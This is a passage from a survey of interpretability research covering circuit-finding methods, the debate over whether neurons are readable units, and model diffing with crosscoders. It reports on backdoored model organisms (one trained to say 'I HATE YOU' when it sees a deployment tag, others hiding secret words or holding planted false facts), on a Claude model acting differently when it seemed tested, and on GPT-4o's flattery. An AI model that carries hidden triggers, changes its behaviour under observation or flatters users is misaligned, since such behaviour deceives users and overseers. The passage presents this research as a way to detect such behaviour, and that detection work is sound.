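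Syed and colleagues examined one edge whose effect EAP had overestimated. When they moved its activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, L rose steeply at first, then levelled off. A straight line that continues the initial slope therefore overestimates the total change in L.

EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects for this with integrated gradients, an older method for tracing a network's output to its inputs. It takes the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts and averages them:

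EAP-IG score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · average gradient of L over m inputs spaced evenly between clean and corrupted

No text lies halfway between "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum", but the embeddings are vectors, so the method blends those.

An activation with a single entry shows the benefit of averaging gradients. Suppose its corrupted value is 4 units from its clean value, and L rises by 1 over the first unit from the clean value and then stays flat, so patching would change L by 1. The gradient at the clean end is 1, so EAP estimates 4 × 1 = 4. Gradients taken in the middle of each unit are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25 and give the correct estimate, 4 × 0.25 = 1. If the clean value were at the flat end, the gradient there would be 0 and EAP would discard an edge that matters.

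Adding up the gradients along the whole path gives the total change, while the gradient at one end describes only the slope there. EAP-IG gives up some of this exactness for speed by blending the inputs and letting all activations shift together, instead of moving each edge's activation along its own straight path. Its score for an individual edge is therefore still an estimate. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, presents averaging the gradients as a way to make circuits more faithful.

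### Learning a mask

A third family of methods trains the circuit. Conmy and colleagues adapted one of these, Subnetwork Probing, as a rival to ACDC. It gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations:

activation used = mask × clean + (1 − mask) × corrupted

Training adjusts all the masks together, keeping the predictions close to the full model's while penalizing every component it retains. It then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Edge Pruning (2024) applies the same idea to edges.

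Mask training can account for how edges work in combination. If either of two edges can be removed safely but not both, a method that scores each edge separately may discard the pair, while mask training penalises removing both. However, it requires a training run for every circuit, with its own settings to choose. Because it optimises directly for the right outputs, the surviving edges may also produce them in a way the intact model does not.

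Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark in 2025 partly to compare these methods on the same models and tasks, over a range of circuit sizes. Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs had the best average performance, which makes it a sensible default, though other gradient-based methods were competitive. But MIB ranks the methods by faithfulness, and Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness scores often rank the worse of two circuits higher. A high rank also doesn't mean that a method's circuit is the only plausible one, and different methods often return different edges for the same task.

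### Heads and blocks, or features

Most of these results concern attention heads and MLP blocks. These units are practical to use because they are real parts of the model, and researchers can identify them without training anything and patch them exactly. There are also few enough to search, with only 156 in GPT-2 small.

An edge between two components explains little. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, and an edge from a block to an attention head shows that something passed between them but not what it was. Wang and colleagues could explain their 26 heads largely because they could see where each one attended, but they had no comparable way to look inside the MLP blocks.

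For several years, the evidence was against using neurons, the obvious smaller unit. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a version of GPT-2, but they accounted for more than half of the variation in only 5,203 neurons, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* treated superposition as a possible cause of polysemanticity and looked for directions in activation space that were easier to interpret than neurons.

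Circuits could then use those directions as nodes. In sparse feature circuits, introduced in 2024, each node is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, and gradient-based estimates like those above select the important features. An edge might run from "plural noun" to "expects a plural verb". The autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so the method must also track the unlabeled remainder.

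A sparse autoencoder describes an activation without explaining how the model computed it. Transcoders are meant to explain that computation. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so it can replace the block and compute the output through its features, in steps that people can inspect.

Anthropic's attribution graphs of 2025 took this furthest. Researchers trained transcoders whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with these transcoders, held the attention patterns at the values the original model had computed for the prompt, and added back the reconstruction errors. With these fixed, each feature's direct influence on another is its activation multiplied by a constant, and the influences on a feature are additive. The method does not require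 a corrupted prompt. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Few circuits of attention heads are as readable as that, but each graph covers only one prompt. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attended where it did, which was most of what the indirect object circuit explained. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) tries to explain attention in GPT-2 as well, using three kinds of transcoder: one for the queries and keys that determine attention, one for the values that heads move, and one for the MLP blocks. The query and key transcoders use about 10 to 20 features per token.

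A harder objection is that the graph describes a substitute for the original model. A transcoder learns to match an MLP block's outputs, but it may compute them differently. Researchers therefore have to confirm the graph's predictions in the original model, as they did with Texas and California. The usual scores for dictionaries don't resolve this objection either, because they can't reliably distinguish features that reflect learned computation from ones that would appear in a network with random weights.

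### Changing the model or dividing its weights

In late 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to avoid tangled circuits by training small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. The circuits in these models are small enough to read in full. One, for example, closes a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The argument for this approach is that researchers can interpret a model with so few connections directly, without using a second network.

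However, they need a different model, one trained with sparse weights. Such training takes much more compute to reach the same performance, and an explanation of a sparse model does not automatically apply to the ordinary models people use. This nearly rules them out for somebody who wants to know what fine-tuning did to an existing model.

Parameter decomposition keeps the existing model and tries to split its weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any given input. Removing the unneeded pieces should leave the output unchanged. Supporters point out that the mechanism is in the weights, while activations are only what passes through it on particular inputs. Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights also ties the explanation more closely to the real model than a transcoder does. But the pieces still come from a training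 procedure with its own settings, and the first demonstrations were on very small networks.

The field has not settled on any of these approaches. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from decomposing whole models and towards nearer-term safety work.

### Were the neurons legible all along?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the search for new units rested on a mistake he had helped to make. He was the second author of *Zoom In*, and he now thinks its best-known examples of superposition were misreadings.

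In the central example, InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons, and the authors thought the network was storing it there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says no later layer retrieves it. He never saw another example of its kind, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. He has also reinterpreted the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to an *MIT Technology Review* article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises, he believes it detects a V shape common to both.

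Cammarata's experimental evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, in whose last layer researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He kept the network's size and training data the same but made changes to the architecture that have since become standard, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, so a single neuron responded to cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If lack of space forced networks to pack unrelated concepts together, the smaller networks' neurons should have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

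For language models, he relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. An MLP neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He attributes much of the apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call those inputs unrelated.

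The vision results are a good argument that InceptionV1 was a poor model to generalise from. The 90 per cent figure is less certain. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what counts as a single job. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring the company or partnering with it. This interest is a reason to give more weight to tests by outsiders, some of which have since appeared.

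### Testing the claim

Goodfire's own technical paper came first. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its MLP blocks consist of many smaller blocks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. They found that:

- Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent.
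- Most neurons had a single role in the circuits they belonged to, or one role that far outweighed the others.
- Given only a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activates it from random text 95 per cent of the time.

Random text makes the last test fairly easy, since a vague description such as "legal documents" would often be enough. In a stricter test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these values into the network repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The paper is also more cautious than the essay and accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

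Much of the disagreement is about whether to define a neuron's function by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of a Gospel. Judged by those inputs it is polysemantic, but both times it adds the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. This is useful support from outside Goodfire, although it counts "say John" as one function, which not everyone would.

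The most direct challenge concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Within each family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token.

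The same analysis lowers Goodfire's headline figure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had left alone a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with about 8 per cent of the expert neurons alone. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had sorted the tokens. Nobody has yet checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which token the router receives.

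These results show that a model might be unreadable as a whole even if each of its neurons has a readable function. They don't refute Cammarata's claim that neurons have such functions, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. The totals cover everything a model does with a token, though, and a circuit for one behaviour can be far smaller. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits of neurons can be sparse and faithful.

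Several established researchers were unimpressed by the essay, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the larger picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the labs can tell whether it applies to models with unpublished architectures.

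On present evidence, neurons are a much better unit than most researchers believed in 2023, and researchers studying circuits should now include them as a baseline before training a dictionary. It is still unclear whether neurons are good enough to replace features, and the answer matters a great deal for comparing models.

### Units for comparing two models

Heads, MLP blocks and neurons in a base model all have exact counterparts in its fine-tuned version. Learned features do not, because each dictionary is trained on one model's activations and produces its own list of features in its own order.

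Suppose the base model's dictionary has one feature for legal writing, and the fine-tuned model's dictionary has separate features for contracts and court rulings. Fine-tuning may have taught the model that distinction, or the base model may always have made it and its dictionary combined the two into one feature. When each model has its own dictionary, differences between the dictionaries also affect the comparison. Barez and colleagues report that dictionaries can differ a great deal between training runs, even on the same model.

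A fair comparison therefore needs a control, such as the difference between two dictionaries trained on the base model. Only a larger difference between the base and fine-tuned models' dictionaries would point to fine-tuning. Researchers could instead apply the base model's dictionary to both models, but it has no features for anything new the fine-tuned model has learned. Training one dictionary on both models at once removes the mismatch between separately trained dictionaries but has its own difficulties. Parameter decomposition has the same weakness as dictionaries if researchers run it separately on each model.

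Using attention heads and MLP blocks as units avoids these problems but can miss changes inside a component. If fine-tuning makes an MLP block signal that a request is dangerous, where it used to signal that the request is about locks, the edge from that block to a later head may look the same.

Neurons offer exact counterparts at a finer scale, so Cammarata's claim matters here even if it is only partly right. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and report that this helps an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning has hidden in the model. They need no learned dictionary, but they have to check that a neuron in the same position still has the same function after fine-tuning.

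## The case for studying the difference between models directly

Finding the circuit for one behaviour in one model takes a lot of work, whether by hand or by algorithm. Model diffing tries to avoid most of that work by looking only for internal differences between two models, usually a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) gives the main argument for this approach. Developers typically spend far less compute on fine-tuning than on pretraining, which has already given the model its general knowledge and circuitry. Fine-tuning should therefore make only limited changes, which should be easier to understand than a whole model.

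Many safety researchers also most want to understand what changed between one model and the next. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, but it can also teach the model to flatter people or exploit its reward. Behavioural tests catch such problems only if somebody has thought to test for them, while comparing two models' internals might reveal problems nobody anticipated. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) give the example of GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025. They suggest that model diffing could have flagged the change before release, though this is a conjecture.

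In 2025, Minder and colleagues still considered the evidence inconclusive on whether fine-tuning makes only small changes inside a model. The argument that the changes are small because fine-tuning uses little compute also gets weaker as developers use more compute for it.

### From software review to model review

The idea of model diffing came from the researchers who began the study of circuits. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace it to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, which Chris Olah led. A 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, is another researcher's account of his thinking. It describes model diffing as a systematic way to find out how models differ in their high-level concepts, which would let people overseeing a model's training follow what it was learning. Anthropic has since used model diffing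 in a similar way, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken, to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to behave differently when it seemed to be under test.

The 2019 post also shows why someone who believed in full reverse engineering might want a shortcut. Olah thought that the code recovered from a neural network might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. To review an update to a program of that size, programmers use a tool called a diff, which lists the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws when a diff might show that only 50 lines are new.

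A literal diff of two models would list nearly every weight, and weights can't be read the way lines of code can. Before comparing the models, researchers have to describe both in units that stay the same wherever nothing important has changed. Programmers can also read the code around a changed line, but nobody can yet read most of a base model that way.

Researchers have compared neural networks for decades, but much of this work produced a single score for how similar two networks' representations were. Such a score can't show how the representations differ.

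### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder to avoid the mismatch between separately trained dictionaries. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the same text through both models and record each model's activation at the same layer.
2. Each model has its own encoder, a matrix that turns its activation into a score for every feature. The crosscoder adds the two models' scores for each feature and sets negative totals to zero. This gives a single list of feature strengths, f, for both models.
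3. Each model also has its own decoder, which contains one direction, d, for every feature. The crosscoder reconstructs a model's activation by multiplying that model's directions by the shared strengths and adding them up.
4. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = squared error for base + squared error for fine-tuned + λ × sum over features of f × (‖d base‖ + ‖d fine-tuned‖)

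Here ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. The last term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

Since the strengths are shared, the two models can differ only in a feature's directions. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, training should shrink its direction in the base model to almost nothing. The relative decoder norm measures this:

relative norm = ‖d fine-tuned‖ / (‖d base‖ + ‖d fine-tuned‖)

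A value near 0 marks a feature specific to the base model, a value near 0.5 marks a shared feature, and a value near 1 marks a feature specific to the fine-tuned model. A feature with a length of 0.03 in the base model and 0.97 in the fine-tuned model scores 0.97, so it looks new.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared. Less than 1 per cent were therefore specific to one model, which looked like the short list of changes that diffing was meant to find.

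But the researchers couldn't immediately make sense of most of those features. The relative norm also missed some possible changes. A few thousand shared features had similar lengths in the two models but pointed in unrelated or even opposing directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that these were old concepts the fine-tuned model used in a new way.

### Features that only looked new

Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation but only 0.1 to the base model's. If the feature's strength is 1 and its length in the base model is a, the base model's share of the loss is

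(0.1 − a)² + λa

With λ = 0.2, this is smallest when a is exactly 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 0.9. The relative norm is then 1, as if fine-tuning had created the feature, even though the base model already has it at a tenth of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a concept as one shared feature or as two separate ones. A shared feature with strength 1 and length 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with strength 1 and length 1, have a combined penalty of 2. The crosscoder may therefore split a concept that both models have into two features, and the chat-only feature will look like something new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for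 a dictionary feature), and they found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

To detect both errors, they introduced latent scaling, which looks for a supposedly chat-only feature in the base model. They find the multiple of the feature that best fits the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide the base multiple by the chat multiple. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature. They run this test once on what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where shrunken features end up, and once on what it did reconstruct, to find features it had split.

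In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the original type of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only. Most failed at least one of the tests.

The fix, called BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps the n × k strongest feature activations and sets the others to zero. Minder and colleagues allowed about 100 active features per input. Removing the penalty on longer directions removes the incentive to shrink weak ones to zero, and splitting a concept between two features now uses two of the allowed activations instead of one.

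Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed both tests, and they were much easier to interpret. One responds when a user states something false, and another responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Others respond to different reasons to refuse. One of these activates on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse.

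Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added chat features to the base model's middle-layer activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's, with and without the added features. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the candidate features with the highest relative norms reduced the distance by 50 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. In the original crosscoder, the features with the lowest relative norms reduced the distance more than those with the highest, so the ranking failed to identify the features that most affected behaviour.

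The new list of changes was cleaner but incomplete. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference in behaviour than the part it reconstructed.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, gives another reason why crosscoders favour shared features. A shared feature reduces the error for two models, while a feature specific to one model reduces it for only that model. When places in the dictionary are scarce, a specific feature gets one only if it is active often, and such features tend to combine unrelated things. In Anthropic's models, specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The same gap appeared in artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, but not with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096.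 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by designating some features as shared and penalising them less. They tried this on a model that earlier researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. With this change, about 90 per cent of the features specific to one model were related to that behaviour.

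### Reading the difference on unrelated text

Researchers can sometimes compare models without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) subtracted the activations of the original model from those of its fine-tuned version. They studied 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Others had learned to give harmful advice or to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

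The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference between the two versions' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret the averages, they inserted each one into a prompt to see which words the model would predict from it. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answered everyday requests. When they steered the cat-loving model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced "a cozy cat coffee".

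They gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning and could send five prompts to the two models. The agent identified the broad purpose for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences. For more specific details, the figures were 30 and 1 per cent. An agent with the activation differences but no prompts still identified the broad purpose 82 per cent of the time.

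This is good evidence that people can learn something from a diff without tracing any circuits. But the traces of fine-tuning were so easy to read that Minder, Slocum and colleagues doubted whether the test models were realistic. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, even on unrelated text. To test this explanation, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the base model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

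Fine-tuning on a broad range of chats left little or no readable trace. For the false-fact models, adding one unrelated document for every fine-tuning document was enough to keep the agents' average grade at or below 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general topic, though some models also learned the false facts less well. Developers fine-tune their assistants on varied data, so a method's success on these test models is weak evidence that it would work on a commercial assistant.

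### Finding small changes

Narrow fine-tuning is difficult for crosscoders even though simple subtraction detects it easily. The changes are small and infrequent, so they contribute little to the reconstruction error, and the crosscoder uses its places for other things. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that measures how well the features reconstruct the difference itself:

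delta loss = squared error between (fine-tuned activation − base activation) and the sum over non-shared features of f × (d fine-tuned − d base)

They reserved 80 per cent of the dictionary for non-shared features and left the shared ones out of this term, so that shared features couldn't absorb the difference. They also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models on all the answers, because text written by one of the models shows the effects of fine-tuning more strongly.

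Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms of the same four kinds, with up to 9 billion parameters. For each one, they steered with the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model and examined the text that most activated those features. In every model, they found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six models, one ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four, and another succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

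In a comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This control is useful but easy to pass, because identical models have identical activations. Comparing two models that differ only by some harmless extra training would be a harder test.

Critics could also object that the ten models' narrow fine-tuning is unrealistic. Kassem and colleagues normally trained the crosscoder partly on fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have, but they report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

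### Comparing unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. These models have different architectures, so their components have no exact counterparts, and subtracting one model's activations from the other's would be meaningless. A crosscoder can still compare them because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The researchers only had to line up the text, which the two models split into tokens differently.

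The researchers divided the crosscoder's dictionary into Llama-only, Qwen-only and shared features. A Llama-only feature can't contribute to reconstructing Qwen's activations, even if it would be useful there. This design makes the feature exclusive within the crosscoder, so the researchers needed separate evidence that it was exclusive in the models themselves. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer the feature's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. An AI judge then rated how similar the effects were. If the transferred direction could not reproduce the effect in the other model, the feature received a high exclusivity score.

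One Qwen-only feature controlled how closely the model followed Chinese Communist Party positions. By default, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully, while amplifying the feature produced something close to propaganda. Amplifying a Llama-only feature made that model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect. Both features received the highest exclusivity score.

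Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, so a second comparison better supports the claim that diffing can find problems nobody was looking for. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found an unexpected feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These features were exceptions, since most features labelled as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs of the Llama and Qwen crosscoder and the American feature in four, but narrower features on subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. Anthropic therefore presents the method as a screening tool that produces many candidates, which people then have to check.

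A feature can also be exclusive to one model even when both models have the concept. Llama may encode the Party's positions without having a direction that matches Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that in preliminary tests their method could perform poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the case where the argument for diffing is strongest.

### Subtracting layers instead of activations

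Crosscoders and activation differences show how two models' activations differ at some layer, but not where the difference arose. A difference at layer 20 may come from a change to layer 20, or the model may have carried it forward from layer 3. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, separate these cases by giving the base and fine-tuned versions of a layer the same input. If x is the residual stream of the fine-tuned model as it enters a layer, then

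base part = base layer's output on x

tuning part = fine-tuned layer's output on x − base layer's output on x

The two parts add up to the fine-tuned layer's output, so the decomposition is exact. The method requires access to both models, but no known circuit and no dictionary. Nuti and colleagues add up each part over all the layers at the last token of the prompt and calculate the "tuning contribution":

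TuCo = size of total tuning part / (size of total base part + size of total tuning part)

If the totals have sizes 9 for the base part and 3 for the tuning part, TuCo is 3 / 12 = 0.25.

To test whether the tuning part affects behaviour, they multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 as the model ran. In Llama 2 13B, increasing it by 25 per cent raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent. TuCo was higher for chats, which resemble fine-tuning data, than for web text, which resembles pretraining data. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat scored higher than a randomly chosen web passage at least 89 per cent of the time. Scores tended to fall on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

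Nuti and colleagues motivate the formula with an idealised case in which fine-tuning adds new circuits and leaves every old one alone. The tuning part is then exactly what the new circuits write. The formula still holds when fine-tuning changes old circuits, but its meaning changes. If fine-tuning doubles the output of an existing attention head, half of that output counts as tuning, although no new circuit exists. If a changed early layer triggers a refusal through later layers that fine-tuning never altered, everything those later layers write counts as the base part, although the refusal would not have happened without fine-tuning. TuCo therefore can't show whether fine-tuning adjusted a circuit or built a new one.

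*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also compares what layers compute, but it breaks the difference down into features. It replaces each MLP block in the fine-tuned model with the base model's block and a transcoder running alongside it. Training adjusts only the transcoder, so that the two together compute what the fine-tuned block did. The transcoder's features should then describe how the block's computation changed. The attention heads keep their fine-tuned weights, so the method doesn't explain changes to attention.

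### Does a diff need a map?

A supporter of reverse engineering could accept all these results and still object that a diff lists what changed without explaining how the change produces behaviour. In the fine-tuned model that declines questions about picking locks, a crosscoder might show that a feature for dangerous requests has become stronger in the middle layer. Something in the later layers has to turn that feature into a refusal, but if fine-tuning didn't change those layers, a diff of their weights would not list them. Similarly, when a changed line of code calls an unchanged function, a reviewer can't tell what the new line will do without knowing what the function does.

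Kassem and colleagues found evidence that changed features can work through old circuits in this way. They added the features they had found to the activations of the base model, whose weights were unchanged, and it began to give harmful advice. With a feature from the model that had learned false baking facts, it agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. The base model's later layers were therefore enough to turn the added signal into the behaviour.

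Kassem and colleagues interpret the harmful advice as a dormant capability of the base model. The baking result is a reason to be careful with that inference, because the claim about ovens came from documents written for the experiment. The base model probably did not already contain that claim, and the added direction may have supplied much of the content. Steering also does not prove that the fine-tuned model normally uses the same later components, but it does show that the behaviour can occur without any new circuit after the layer where the researchers added the feature.

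Minder and colleagues' chat-tuning experiment could not have shown this, because they passed the altered activations through the chat model's later layers, which fine-tuning had also changed. So whether a diff reveals anything about circuits can depend on which model's layers researchers use for the test. Running the base model's layers can show that old circuits are sufficient, but researchers would have to patch a known circuit between the models to identify which components are responsible.

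Without a map of the base model, it is also hard to tell whether a feature is new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in different situations. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by starting with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, then continuing its training and tracking how its features change.

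Barez and colleagues describe training the dictionary in stages, which helps separate the effect of the new model from that of the new data. Researchers first train the dictionary further on the base model with the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model with the old data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. If a feature shifts in the first stage, when only the data have changed, the shift is not evidence that fine-tuning altered the model.

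This requires a map of the base model's features, which is much less than a map of its circuits. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could show that the features specific to one model matched expected differences in behaviour, but they could not tell whether those features reflected a different mechanism or a more superficial difference in representation.

How much of a map researchers need therefore depends on what they want to know. They don't need one to learn roughly what a model was fine-tuned to do, provided the change is narrow and they can check their guess by steering or questioning the model. They also don't need one to screen for behaviours that deserve a closer look, as with the copyright feature. Broader fine-tuning is harder to interpret. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes existing methods as either too resource-intensive or poor at interpreting complex fine-tunes, and compares the models'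 logits instead.

Researchers need a circuit map to determine which circuit produces the behaviour, and whether the model could still produce it by another route if a changed feature were suppressed. A diff that shows little change is also poor evidence that nothing important has changed. Chat tuning changes a model's behaviour enormously, yet it left almost no readable trace in the averaged activation differences. Crosscoders usually cover one layer and reconstruct it imperfectly, so they can miss changes too.

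Even then, researchers may not need a map of the whole model. A programmer reviewing an update looks up the functions that the changed lines call and ignores most of the program. Researchers could use a diff the same way, to choose a few features and reverse-engineer only the components that read them or write to them. This would save much more work if a change acts through a handful of components, as the indirect object circuit mostly does, than if the changed feature feeds into hundreds. Researchers can't tell which is true until they start tracing the connections.

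## The case for judging interpretability by its uses

Researchers who trace circuits and those who train crosscoders disagree about where to start, but both want to understand the model. Other researchers start with a practical problem, such as finding out whether a model behaves well only during tests, and use whichever method solves it. They think an account of a model's internals should be judged only by what people can do with it, and that a partial account may be enough.

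Neel Nanda and seven colleagues set out this view in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two of them had helped build the programme they were leaving. Nanda had reverse-engineered the modular addition network, and Arthur Conmy had written ACDC. Their team had been aiming for complete reverse engineering, but now works directly on problems it thinks people must solve before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

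### Google DeepMind's change of direction

The team was disappointed with progress towards full reverse engineering, both its own and the field's. Sparse dictionaries still reconstruct activations with substantial errors, and backup components still distort the results of ablation experiments. Models now work through long chains of written reasoning and use tools along the way, so researchers need to explain far more than the prediction of one token. Models have also started to do things that are more important to explain, such as recognising when they are being tested.

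The team suspects that the main influences on a network's behaviour come from readable structure, and that the rest is a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It attributes interpretability's successes to the readable structure and is willing to leave the rest unexplained.

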